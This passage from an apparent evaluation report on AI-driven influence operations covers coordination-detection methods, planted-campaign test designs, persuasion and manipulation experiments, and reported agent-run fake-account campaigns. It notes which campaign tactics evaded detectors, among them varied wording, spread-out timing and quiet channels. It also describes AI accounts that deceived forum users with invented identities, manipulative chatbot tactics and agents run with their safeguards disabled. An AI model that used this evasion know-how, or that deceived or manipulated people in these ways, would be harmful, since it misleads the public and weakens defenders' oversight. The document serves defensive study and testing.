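The software behind the posts can link accounts too. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (Pote, Flammini and Menczer, 2026) examines 43 operations that Twitter took down between 2018 and 2021. One family of posting apps appeared in 12 apparently unrelated campaigns, which suggests that the operators were renting the same service. Adding data on posting apps to a detector improved it modestly but consistently. X no longer shares this data with outsiders but presumably still has it, so a test with outside defenders may understate what the platform's own team could find.

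### From signals to a suspicion score

A coordination detector turns these signals into a graph, in which each account is a point and a line between two accounts shows how much their behaviour overlaps. The main difficulty is deciding how much overlap is suspicious, because two newspapers covering the same war will publish many similar posts without coordinating.

One solution is to divide by activity. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, calculate the strength of the tie between two accounts as:

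tie = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by the first account × posts by the second)

Suppose the crane operator has written 40 posts and the student 90, with 12 matching pairs. Their tie is 12/√(40 × 90), or 0.2. Two newspapers with 1,000 and 4,000 posts might have 100 matching pairs, but their tie would be only 100/√(1,000 × 4,000), or 0.05. An account's suspicion score is the sum of its five strongest ties.

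Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, go further and ask how surprising an overlap is. Their method has six steps:

1. Record which posts, hashtags and links each account shared, and drop accounts with too little activity to judge.
2. Connect each account to the items it shared.
3. Calculate how similar each pair of accounts is, giving more weight to rare items.
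4. Simulate equally active accounts that pick items at random, with popular items more likely. The share of simulated pairs at least as similar as the real pair is its *p-value*, so a small p-value means a surprising overlap.
5. Multiply the pair's p-values for posts, hashtags and links.
6. Multiply the results across all of an account's partners and rank the accounts.

The fourth step matters a great deal. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts had nearly the same similarity, about 0.74, but fewer than 1% of random pairs were as similar for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair.

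Silva and colleagues tested the method on nine state operations. The average AUROC was about 0.75, but it ranged from 1.0 for a Venezuelan operation to 0.34 for an Iranian one. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector tended to rank ordinary accounts as more suspicious than the campaign's. The first step also removed about half of the roughly 10,000 campaign accounts before scoring, so even a perfect ranking would have missed them.

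Many methods then prune the graph, keeping only the strongest ties or the best-connected accounts. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a trade-off in which stricter pruning flags fewer genuine users but misses more of the campaign.

### The argument about AI swarms

Real operators left these traces partly because they would have needed a large staff to give a thousand accounts their own voices and habits. A language model can do this cheaply.

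Whether a whole network of fake accounts can be detected is central to the argument of *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which *Science* published in 2026. The paper defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, pursue shared goals while varying tone and content, adapt in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. Detectors look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and that similarity shrinks if each member of a swarm writes and posts in its own way.

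Accounts with a shared goal have to push in the same direction, which may leave a trace even if no two posts share a sentence. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, agents that knew their teammates developed denser networks and more similar messages, both of which detectors look for. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023) describes similar patterns in fox8, an early real network whose accounts often linked to the same websites, used similar hashtags and interacted with each other. Botometer, which scores accounts one at a time, did not identify them.

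Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested whether a network of fake channels can be detected on Telegram. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran in 2025. They then inserted campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 fake channels written by a language model into copies of this data, without posting anything to Telegram, so they knew which channels were fake. The campaigns spread invented stories, such as one about a fictitious relief group, and each fake channel also published ten ordinary posts a day as cover.

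| What the detector compares | AUROC, easier campaigns | AUROC, harder campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 (copied posts) | 0.36–0.53 (each channel writes its own version) |
| Timing | 0.95–0.97 (all post within five minutes) | 0.42–0.54 (posts spread over hours) |
| Similar wording | 0.86–0.93 (reworded stories with distinctive names) | 0.63 (only five channels) |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 (four campaign posts a day per channel) | 0.87–0.94 (one vague campaign post a day) |

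A detector for shared links worked perfectly on campaigns whose posts had a link in common but was useless on the rest. The first three rows support Schroeder and colleagues, since ordinary variation defeated or weakened detectors that depend on surface similarity. The last row is better news for defenders, because a program that compares the meaning of messages found every campaign that posted often, including those split between Russian and English.

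The quiet campaigns were harder to detect than their respectable AUROCs suggest. Of the ten channels that the meaning-based detector ranked as most suspicious, an average of one was fake in the easier quiet campaign and 0.3 in the harder one. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the harder campaign, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics and none of the Israeli channels, although there were only eight of those. Some of these apparent false alarms may be correct, since nobody knows whether the channels assumed to be real include an undiscovered campaign.

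Using quiet channels to avoid detection cut the number of campaign messages delivered to a quarter. An operator might make up the difference with more accounts, but each quiet campaign had only ten, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger quiet network would stay hidden.

### Why many posts can reveal what one cannot

A detector can also pool evidence from many posts to judge whether a model wrote them. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, gives the example of a Twitter account, where one post may be impossible to classify but a defender can usually read hundreds.

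The effect is easiest to see with the *Bhattacharyya coefficient*, or BC, which measures the overlap between human and machine text. If h(x) is the chance that a human writes post x and m(x) is the chance that the model does, then:

BC = the sum of √(h(x) × m(x)) over all possible posts

BC is 1 if humans and the model write every post equally often, and 0 if they never write the same one. It also sets limits on the total variation distance (TV), which determines how well the best possible detector can do:

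1 − BC ≤ TV ≤ √(1 − BC²)

Suppose BC is 0.99 for a single post. TV is then at most about 0.14, so even the best detector has an AUROC of no more than 0.63. If the posts are independent, their coefficients multiply:

0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007

Over 500 posts, TV is therefore at least 0.99.

| Independent posts | Overlap (BC) | TV is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
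| 200 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.99 |

*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the error rate of the best possible detector as (1 − TV)/2 when human and machine authors are equally common. In this example, this error rate is at least 43% for one post and below 0.4% for 500 posts.

Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that the number of independent posts needed for a given AUROC grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between machine and human writing. If a better model halves that distance, a defender needs about four times as many posts. In one of their experiments, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it judged two passages together instead of one.

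#### Real posts are not independent

The crane operator account always writes about wages in the same voice, often to the same people, so its fiftieth post adds little evidence to the first forty-nine. If 500 posts consist of 25 groups of 20 near-copies, they carry about as much evidence as 25 separate posts. The overlap is then 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78, and the guaranteed total variation distance (TV) drops from 0.99 to 0.22.

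Real residents also have consistent writing habits, so if one person's style happens to resemble a chatbot's, 500 of their posts may only make a detector more confident in the wrong answer. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to dependent text and find that the more dependent the text is, the more of it the defender needs. The calculation also assumes that the detector has the exact probabilities that humans and the model would write each post, which no real detector has.

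Honest residents use chatbots too, so a defender still has to show that accounts are working together. Accounts that keep making the same unusual argument on the same evening are evidence of this, because unconnected residents should have no reason to do so. But residents can also post alike because they read the same news or because a residents' association sent them a template letter.

### Why most alarms can be false

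Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms, because campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 10 million accounts and 1,000 of them belong to a campaign. A detector catches 95% of campaign accounts and wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones:

- Correct flags: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- False alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct (950 of 100,940). At ten minutes per flagged account, one person would need about eight years to check them all. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

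Fake accounts are rarely as scarce in published tests as they are on real platforms. Silva and colleagues used data with 2,822 accounts, after filtering, from a campaign linked to the United Arab Emirates and only 450 ordinary accounts. If a detector had flagged accounts at random, 86% of them would have been fake. The collection that Pote and colleagues used includes a harder case, a Russian operation with 20 accounts among 25,550 ordinary ones.

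A second detector helps if its errors differ from the first one's. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent, both detectors would flag about 903 campaign accounts and 1,000 genuine ones, so nearly half of the accounts flagged twice would belong to the campaign. In practice the errors probably overlap, because a busy account that relays news looks suspicious by several measures. Investigators can also start with tight clusters of flagged accounts, though fan clubs and political parties form clusters too.

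### Planting a known campaign

Some claims that AI campaigns escape detection aren't backed by any measurement of detection. *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026), a report from a NATO-accredited research centre, describes a seven-day AI campaign that platform defences failed to stop, but it doesn't give the number of accounts the platforms flagged or how long any account survived. The report sensibly recommends looking for coordination instead of policing individual posts.

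A red team could measure concealment by planting a campaign whose members it knows, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did, and giving people a realistic chance to find it:

1. The model runs a campaign in a closed environment, and the testers keep a list of its accounts.
2. The testers insert the accounts into an archive of genuine traffic. They also prepare archives with no planted campaign, so that defenders can't assume there is something to find.
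3. Defenders who have not seen the list receive an archive, a fixed amount of time and a fixed budget. The archive reaches them day by day, as it would on a live platform.
4. The testers record when the defenders first identify the campaign, what share of its accounts they find and how many genuine accounts they wrongly accuse.

The blind defenders are the main addition to the Telegram experiment. To report false alarms, Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's cut-off at the point where it caught 80% of the fake channels. This required knowing which channels were fake, but a working investigator has to choose a cut-off without that information.

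An evaluation needs to report detection results alongside a measure of what the campaign achieved, because a model that creates thirty accounts and never posts will evade every defender. If a newer model is harder to detect only because it posts less, its concealment has not improved in a way that would help an operator.

The average time to detection can also mislead when some campaigns are never found. Suppose defenders find three of eight campaigns, on days 3, 5 and 10, and miss the other five by the deadline on day 14. The three detection times average six days, but most of the campaigns were still undetected after two weeks. The testers should report the share of all campaigns found by each day.

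#### Why the background should be real

Leaving the campaign on the simulated platform where the model ran it would be simpler, but could make the campaign look much better hidden than it is. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also inserted campaigns into a simulation in which a language model wrote the posts of 100 channels. The meaning-based detector had been perfect on one of these campaigns in the real data, but its AUROC in the simulation was about 0.6.

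This was partly because the fake channels published more cover posts in the simulation, but mainly because the simulated channels all sounded alike. The detector measured a typical ordinary channel in the simulation as about 40 times as coordinated with its neighbours as one in the real data, so the whole population looked like one campaign. Schroeder and colleagues recommend simulated swarms for testing detectors, and this result suggests that testers should first check whether the simulated public is as varied as a real one.

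Real archives have a different weakness because nobody in them can respond to the planted accounts. In the simulation, ordinary channels that followed the fake ones began to repeat the campaign's stories, and the detector flagged many of them. People persuaded by a campaign on a real platform could also look like its members, and a test on archived traffic can't measure that kind of mistake.

### When nobody finds the campaign

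Suppose a developer runs the planted-campaign test eight times, as many runs as Anthropic uses for each scenario at each size, and the defenders find nothing. This doesn't show that the campaigns are undetectable. If defenders have a probability p of finding each campaign, and the runs are independent, the chance that they miss all eight is:

(1 − p)⁸

The highest value of p that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

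p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.31

The true detection rate could therefore be as high as about 31%. An operator who ran ten campaigns at that rate would have a 2% chance of avoiding detection in all of them. A tester would need 29 runs without a detection to show that the rate is below 10%, and 59 to show that it is below 5%.

The limit applies only to defenders with the same skills, data and budget. If one team examines all eight archives, the runs are not fully independent, because a team that overlooks a type of evidence once will probably overlook it again. Using several teams would give a better estimate. Real campaigns that nobody finds are never recorded, so researchers can count misses only by planting campaigns themselves.

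### Defenders who adapt

Defenders who have seen one campaign should be better at finding the next. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) examined detection with and without that experience, using data from a five-day experiment on a private social network. Of the network's 305 accounts, 80 were bots from four campaigns. The software controlling the bots had learned by trial and error, rewarded for influencing users and penalized when a detector suspended an account.

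The human participants could report suspected bots each day. They never reported 38 of the 80 bots, and they didn't improve over the five days, though nobody told them whether their reports were right. When the researchers gave more weight to reports from the more accurate participants, 67% of the flagged accounts were bots, and these made up 51% of all the bots.

Detectors that had never seen these campaigns did poorly. One flagged every account as a bot and was right 51% of the time, so about half of the accounts in that comparison must have been bots. Another, based on the language model Llama 3.1 70B, was right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing. After training on other accounts from the same experiment, it was right 71% of the time, and the share of bots it caught rose from 48% to 79%. Several retrained detectors combined with the human reports were right 87% of the time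 and caught 68% of the bots.

These gains required correct labels, which a real defender would have only after an investigation. La Gatta and colleagues also tried retraining the detectors each day on the participants' reports. This improved the Llama detector's overall score by 20% on the fourth day but lowered it on the second and third, when there were few reports.

A planted-campaign test should therefore have several rounds and report each one separately. The first round would show how long a campaign can last against defenders who have never seen that kind before. After each round, the testers would show the defenders which accounts were fake and let them update their methods. The testers should also tell the model which of its accounts the defenders caught, since Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to respond by imitating the patterns of genuine grassroots movements.

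Over repeated rounds, the defenders could also learn to recognise one model's habits, such as a common way of opening a reply, without getting better at finding campaigns in general. To check for this, the testers could save a campaign by a different model for the final round.

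## Checking the tests against real audiences and real campaigns

Planting a campaign in archived traffic can show whether defenders notice it, but not whether it would change anyone's mind, because the people in the archive never saw it. To learn that, researchers have to run experiments with human participants or study real campaigns. Experiments can measure changes of opinion fairly precisely, though seldom under conditions close to those of a real campaign. When investigators study real campaigns, they can usually see how far the material spread but not how it affected people's opinions.

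### How far one conversation moves people

In a typical experiment, people state an opinion, chat with a model instructed to change it, and then state their opinion again. The largest study of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the UK. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained.

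Conversations full of factual claims were the most persuasive. Training a model to persuade, or instructing it to use a lot of information, increased the effect more than tailoring the arguments to each person. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. If the finding about tailoring holds for campaigns, a model may score well for writing a separate argument for every tenant in the harbour town, even though this targeting hardly affects the vote.

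In a companion study in *Nature*, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), participants in the United States, Canada and Poland each talked to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in a real election. Among about 2,300 Americans, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. American voters had been hearing about both candidates for years, which may be why they moved less.

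Agreeing with a model is easier than acting on what it says, so Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used eight real UK petitions and counted only participants who completed every step of signing. The conversations had sizable effects on signing too, but signing a petition just after a conversation is a much smaller commitment than voting weeks later.

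### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

All these studies measured persuasion in general. Google DeepMind's researchers define manipulation more narrowly, as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for instance through guilt or false urgency. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, in nine studies of public policy, finance and health.

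The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first group read cards arguing for one side. The second chatted with a model that had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive. The third chatted with a model that also had a hidden goal but was instructed to use manipulative tactics. The table shows how many of the people who began on the opposite side switched to the one the cards or the model favoured.

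| Topic | Read cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The cards were also one-sided, and no one in the study went without arguments, so these figures measure what a conversation adds to reading. A campaign that mostly publishes posts is more like the cards than the chats.

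In the policy studies, 30.3% of the responses from the model told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the model that only had a hidden goal. Yet the two models did not differ significantly in how many people they won over. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion. A tester who counts the manipulative sentences in a campaign is therefore measuring the model's misconduct, but not necessarily how well the campaign works.

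The models also influenced what people did, though less consistently. About 40% of those who had chatted about policy were willing to sign a petition, compared with 34% of those who had read cards. Donations to a matching cause did not differ significantly. In the finance studies, 60–62% of the people who had chatted with a model staked part of a bonus on their chosen investment, while 52% of the card readers did.

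Results also differed between countries. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed statistically significant differences, so a test on British residents may be a poor guide to an Indian election. Akbulut and colleagues measured every outcome in the same session as the conversation, so they can't say how long any changes lasted. They also studied only conversations between one person and one model, and excluded using a model to produce material for influence campaigns.

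### Why the effects shrink in ordinary use

Researchers pay participants in these experiments to spend several minutes on a political topic. A tenant scrolling through her phone has no such reason to read what the crane operator thinks about wages. The experiments measure how persuasive a message is once somebody attends to it, and a campaign's total effect also depends on how many people do:

change in the vote = share of voters reached × effect on those voters

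If a conversation moves 21% of the people who have one, and 2% of voters have one, the result shifts by 0.42 percentage points.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured both parts of this formula in the same population. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot began arguing against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

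Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely opinions vary). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also treated one survey question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a vote. On that measure, stealth persuasion shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

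Part of the gap arose because the message often never arrived. The chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the stealth group never encountered it. This was after the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of having at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives an estimate for the people the message reached:

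0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. So failing to reach people explains a factor of about two in the difference, and the weakness of the message among those it did reach explains about five. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Repetition didn't make up for this. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their opinions shifted no more.

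The effect may also have faded. It was 0.099 among people who had an opportunity for such a conversation in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. Velez and colleagues warn against interpreting this difference as causal, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in. A side experiment gives firmer evidence about duration. Participants paid to discuss social media with a favourably biased version of the chatbot moved 0.168 standard deviations in its favour, and 0.101 remained three weeks later.

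Compared with people whose chatbot stayed neutral, the stealth group rated theirs as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. An operator who pushed harder for a larger effect would presumably make more users suspicious.

This experiment imitates a company secretly steering its own chatbot, which isn't quite the threat that campaign tests address. A fake resident can bring up the harbour unprompted, and may be more convincing than a chatbot because it seems to have a life and a stake in the town. But a reader can scroll past a post in half a second, while these participants had agreed to hold at least ten conversations a week. The researchers also chose basic income because few people have firm views on it. An experiment with fake accounts could find a larger or smaller effect, but I expect it would be closer to the stealth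 result than to the effect of a conversation that someone has agreed to finish.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure persuasion among people who did not know they were in an experiment. From late 2024 until early 2025, they ran AI-controlled accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The moderators did not know either. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed identities such as rape survivor or trauma counsellor. For some replies, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender and political views from their past posts, so that the argument could appeal to that person.

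Users of the forum award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. In a draft of their results, the researchers reported that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human comments. Replies tailored to the user did barely better than generic ones, which fits the finding in *Science*.

This is some of the only evidence of undisclosed AI accounts persuading people on a real platform, but it doesn't transfer easily to others. People come to this forum to hear opposing arguments, unlike most readers of the crane operator's posts. A delta records what someone was willing to concede in public, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. The comparison with human commenters was not randomized, since people choose which posts to answer and how much effort to put in.

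After the moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, users and Reddit condemned it, and the researchers decided not to publish. Users had not agreed to take part and had no chance to withdraw. Some had discussed painful subjects with a made-up person who claimed to have suffered similar abuse. The forum's rules also required people to disclose AI-generated comments.

The objections were to the features that made the experiment realistic. Asking for consent makes participants warier. If testers disclose what the accounts are, the test no longer covers concealment, and if they invent the topic, people have little reason to resist or care. Akbulut and colleagues accepted some of these losses by inventing the charities and food supplements in their studies. Afterwards, they explained the deception in a video and used a quiz to check that participants had understood. Velez and colleagues'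 participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material.

To study fake accounts, a tester could recruit people to use a private network for several weeks, tell them in advance that some accounts might not be what they seem, and reveal everything at the end. La Gatta and colleagues used a private network of this kind in a five-day experiment on detection. A longer run could show whether participants come to trust a persona, one of the human outcomes in Anthropic's Tier 2. Researchers still couldn't ethically try to swing a real referendum, so the only evidence about that kind of effect comes from real campaigns run without ethical review.

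### Campaigns that agents ran

In September 2026, *The New York Times* described what may be the first real campaigns in which AI agents handled every stage (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). The article relied on US officials and security researchers, many of them unnamed. These sources said the operators used Chinese open-source models, usually with the safeguards switched off. Hundreds of agents opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated their messages. Investigators traced campaigns to the Chinese and Iranian states and to two private companies in Israel.

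The sources called the campaigns crude. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a fuller reprint of the article, reports that nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts during the first half of the year. The accounts posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, posted memes and criticism of the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Their following was substantial for fake accounts, but a follower may never see a given post, and some followers may have been fake themselves.

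A US security official said that AI agents run by IntelEye, a company in Tel Aviv, had created thousands of accounts, which commented on the upcoming Israeli election and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. The company denies running influence campaigns and calls the work defensive research. In The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026), IntelEye co-founder Maor Sellek says the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave them to agents built on a DeepSeek model, but only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the agents were not very successful at increasing engagement.

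If Sellek is right, people acquired the accounts, a task Anthropic's test now leaves to the model, and nine out of ten accounts were useless. Posting both for and against Netanyahu is also odd for a campaign with a political goal. It would fit a research project, but also an attempt to inflame an argument, like the polarization scenario in Anthropic's test.

### What OpenAI found in August and October

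OpenAI's cases involve much less autonomy. In the August case, the operators who promoted the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank with the copied articles, also had ChatGPT write replies to real users on Substack, design logos for a dozen Telegram channels and summarise the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI reported that typical posts received few views, while the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

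In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) described two further cases. The company named one Dark Clark, after "Mia Clark", a persona that Russian operators appear to have used to control a research centre in Latin America. Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) recounts that the operators hired real researchers there and paid them salaries. The centre published more than 60 articles, many with original research, and its staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

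Dark Clark's operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they also used it to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

The operation's most effective trick relied on impersonation rather than a fake crowd. By their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed Peruvian schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. The Peruvian and Polish press then covered the events, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted. OpenAI confirmed the press coverage. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind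 "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that OpenAI also found the operators taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. Their internal reports are therefore unreliable evidence of impact.

In the other October case, Iranian operators invented seven journalists and offered editors articles about the US-Iran conflict. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. Antoniuk reports that nearly 100 pieces appeared in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew very few likes, views or replies.

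### Grading impact from 1 to 6

OpenAI rates these cases on the *Breakout Scale*, which grades how far a campaign has spread beyond where it started. Ben Nimmo, who also co-wrote the ten-link chain of campaign stages, devised the scale for the Brookings Institution.

| Category | What has happened | OpenAI's 2026 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The campaign stays in one community on one platform | |
| 2 | It reaches several communities on one platform, or one community on several platforms | The Iranian comments |
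| 3 | It reaches several communities on several platforms | The Burke Institute, at the lower end |
| 4 | Established media outlets carry it | The Iranian articles |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other prominent people amplify it | Dark Clark |
| 6 | It leads to a change of policy, violence or another concrete action | |

Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted. None of the five operations in the company's first report on such operations, in May 2024, scored above Category 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024).

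The scale is practical because an investigator can apply it without surveying anybody, but it doesn't measure belief. One reaction from a politician can lift a campaign to Category 5 even if no reader changes their mind, while a campaign that convinced thousands of people in a single Facebook group would remain in Category 1. The steps between categories also aren't equal in size, so it makes no sense to average the ratings or to say that Dark Clark had two and a half times the impact of the Iranian comments.

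The rating also covers a whole operation, including the parts that people carried out. Dark Clark's Category 5 is therefore not a measure of ChatGPT's impact alone, since much of the operation relied on salaried researchers and a forged email to schools. OpenAI concluded that both October operations closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the workflows made easier.

### How the simulations compare

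The agent-run campaigns look much like the simulations. In both, agents run many accounts on several social platforms with little human help. Operators who switch off an open model's safeguards are also using something close to the helpful-only models in capability tests, which supports testing those models. But the real agents ran on different models from the ones Anthropic scored, so their crudeness is weak evidence of what Mythos 5.1 could do.

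The simulated campaigns were much larger relative to their audiences than IntelEye's. Buitrago López and colleagues let their simulated campaigns control up to 45% of a network, and *IO Factory* had one campaign agent for every ten ordinary users. If a million Israelis used the platforms where IntelEye's 1,000 working accounts were active, those accounts made up about 0.1% of users. A simulation with that proportion of campaign accounts would probably show much less influence, unless the platform's recommendation system favoured the campaign.

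A bigger difference is that the highest-rated operations spread through institutions. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and those that placed material in real media outlets tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The published descriptions of the simulators mention no editors to pitch to, schools to deceive or local researchers to hire. The harbour company's model could score almost perfectly by managing its fake residents and still get no further than Category 2 in the real world.

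A simulated editor would be easy to add but would have the same circularity problem as the simulated voters. Testers could instead recruit working editors and send them a mixture of genuine and model-written pitches over a few months, without telling them which were which. The editors would publish none of the pitched pieces until the test was over. This would test the route that served the Iranian operators best without misleading the public.

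### Known campaigns are the ones somebody caught

Every case so far became public because an investigator found it. The best-hidden campaigns are missing from the record, and this *selection effect* can badly distort the picture. Suppose operators run 100 campaigns, 80 of them careless and 20 careful, and investigators find half of the careless ones but only one in 20 of the careful ones:

| | Careless | Careful |
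|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that exist | 80 | 20 |
| Found | 40 | 1 |
| Not found | 40 | 19 |

Of all operators, 20% are careful, and the share is 32% among the campaigns still running unnoticed. A researcher who studied only the 41 known campaigns would conclude that about 2% of operators are careful.

OpenAI's cases are also a selective sample, because the company can investigate only people who use its products. The Burke Institute inquiry began with posts that ChatGPT had written and led to the rest of the operation. An operator who runs an open model on private hardware leaves no such evidence with a developer. The low level of autonomy in OpenAI's cases may therefore reflect who still uses ChatGPT for this work more than how far automation has gone elsewhere.

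Undiscovered campaigns may be more or less effective than known ones. Attention helps investigators: a false story that reaches a parliament is likely to have journalists looking into its origin, while a network that nobody reads can survive for years. Known cases may understate how well operators can hide and overstate how many people they typically reach.

Even the campaigns that investigators caught had time to take effect. The Iranian articles that OpenAI identified date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the invented journalists were publishing for about 15 months.

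### Do such campaigns change opinions at all?

Sceptics can point to a long record of campaigns that hardly anyone noticed. In *Cheap Tricks*, the social network analysis company Graphika found that some AI-enabled operations depend on mass-produced, low-quality content and get minimal engagement. Nimmo said in a 2024 NPR story, carried by LAist, that AI helps operators produce more text and better translations, but that their main difficulty is getting the text in front of people in a way that seems credible. The stealth experiment supports this view, since even a chatbot that people used every day struggled to deliver its message.

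Those who are more worried can reply that AI is starting to help with credibility too. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the language of the Iranian articles authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. The Clemson research on stories about the Ukrainian president also suggested that public opinion may be the wrong measure. A campaign aimed at a few editors and officials doesn't need to persuade the wider public. Peruvian schools held events and governments issued denials without any measurable shift in what the public believed.

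I think the sceptics are right about ordinary fake-account campaigns, which probably change very few minds. They have much less evidence about operations that work through trusted institutions, or about agents that could one day hold long, friendly conversations with thousands of people at once. In many of the experiments a single conversation had a large effect, though in Google DeepMind's health studies the model given only a hidden goal persuaded no more people than the cards did. So far, the operators' main problem has been getting people to have such a conversation.

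Much of the disagreement is also about effects too small for existing studies to settle. On the imaginary ballot about basic income, Velez and colleagues estimated the effect of stealth persuasion at 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7. Their data are compatible with no effect, and also with one that would decide a close referendum. The estimate came from 2,566 people and had a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 1.36 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of one point at the usual 5% significance level, the standard error has to be 2.8 times smaller than the effect, so the same design would need roughly:

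2,566 × (1.36 × 2.8)² ≈ 37,000 people

That is about 14 times the number who took part. The task is even harder for a real campaign, because there is no second electorate, unexposed to the campaign, to compare with.

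## Does the released model refuse to help?

A safeguard test measures how often an operator who wants to run a campaign on a commercial model can get the model to cooperate. Unlike a capability test, it uses the finished model, and the red-teamers succeed when that model complies with a harmful request. One reproducible harmful answer is enough to prove a weakness, but even a thousand refusals can't rule one out, because a request that nobody tried might still work.

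### Anthropic's election tests

Anthropic's usage policy forbids using Claude to run deceptive political campaigns, create fake digital content to influence political debate, commit voter fraud, interfere with voting systems or mislead people about how to vote. In the simpler of Anthropic's two election tests, Claude receives each of the 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests once, with no follow-up. A harmful request might ask for election misinformation, and a legitimate one for campaign material.

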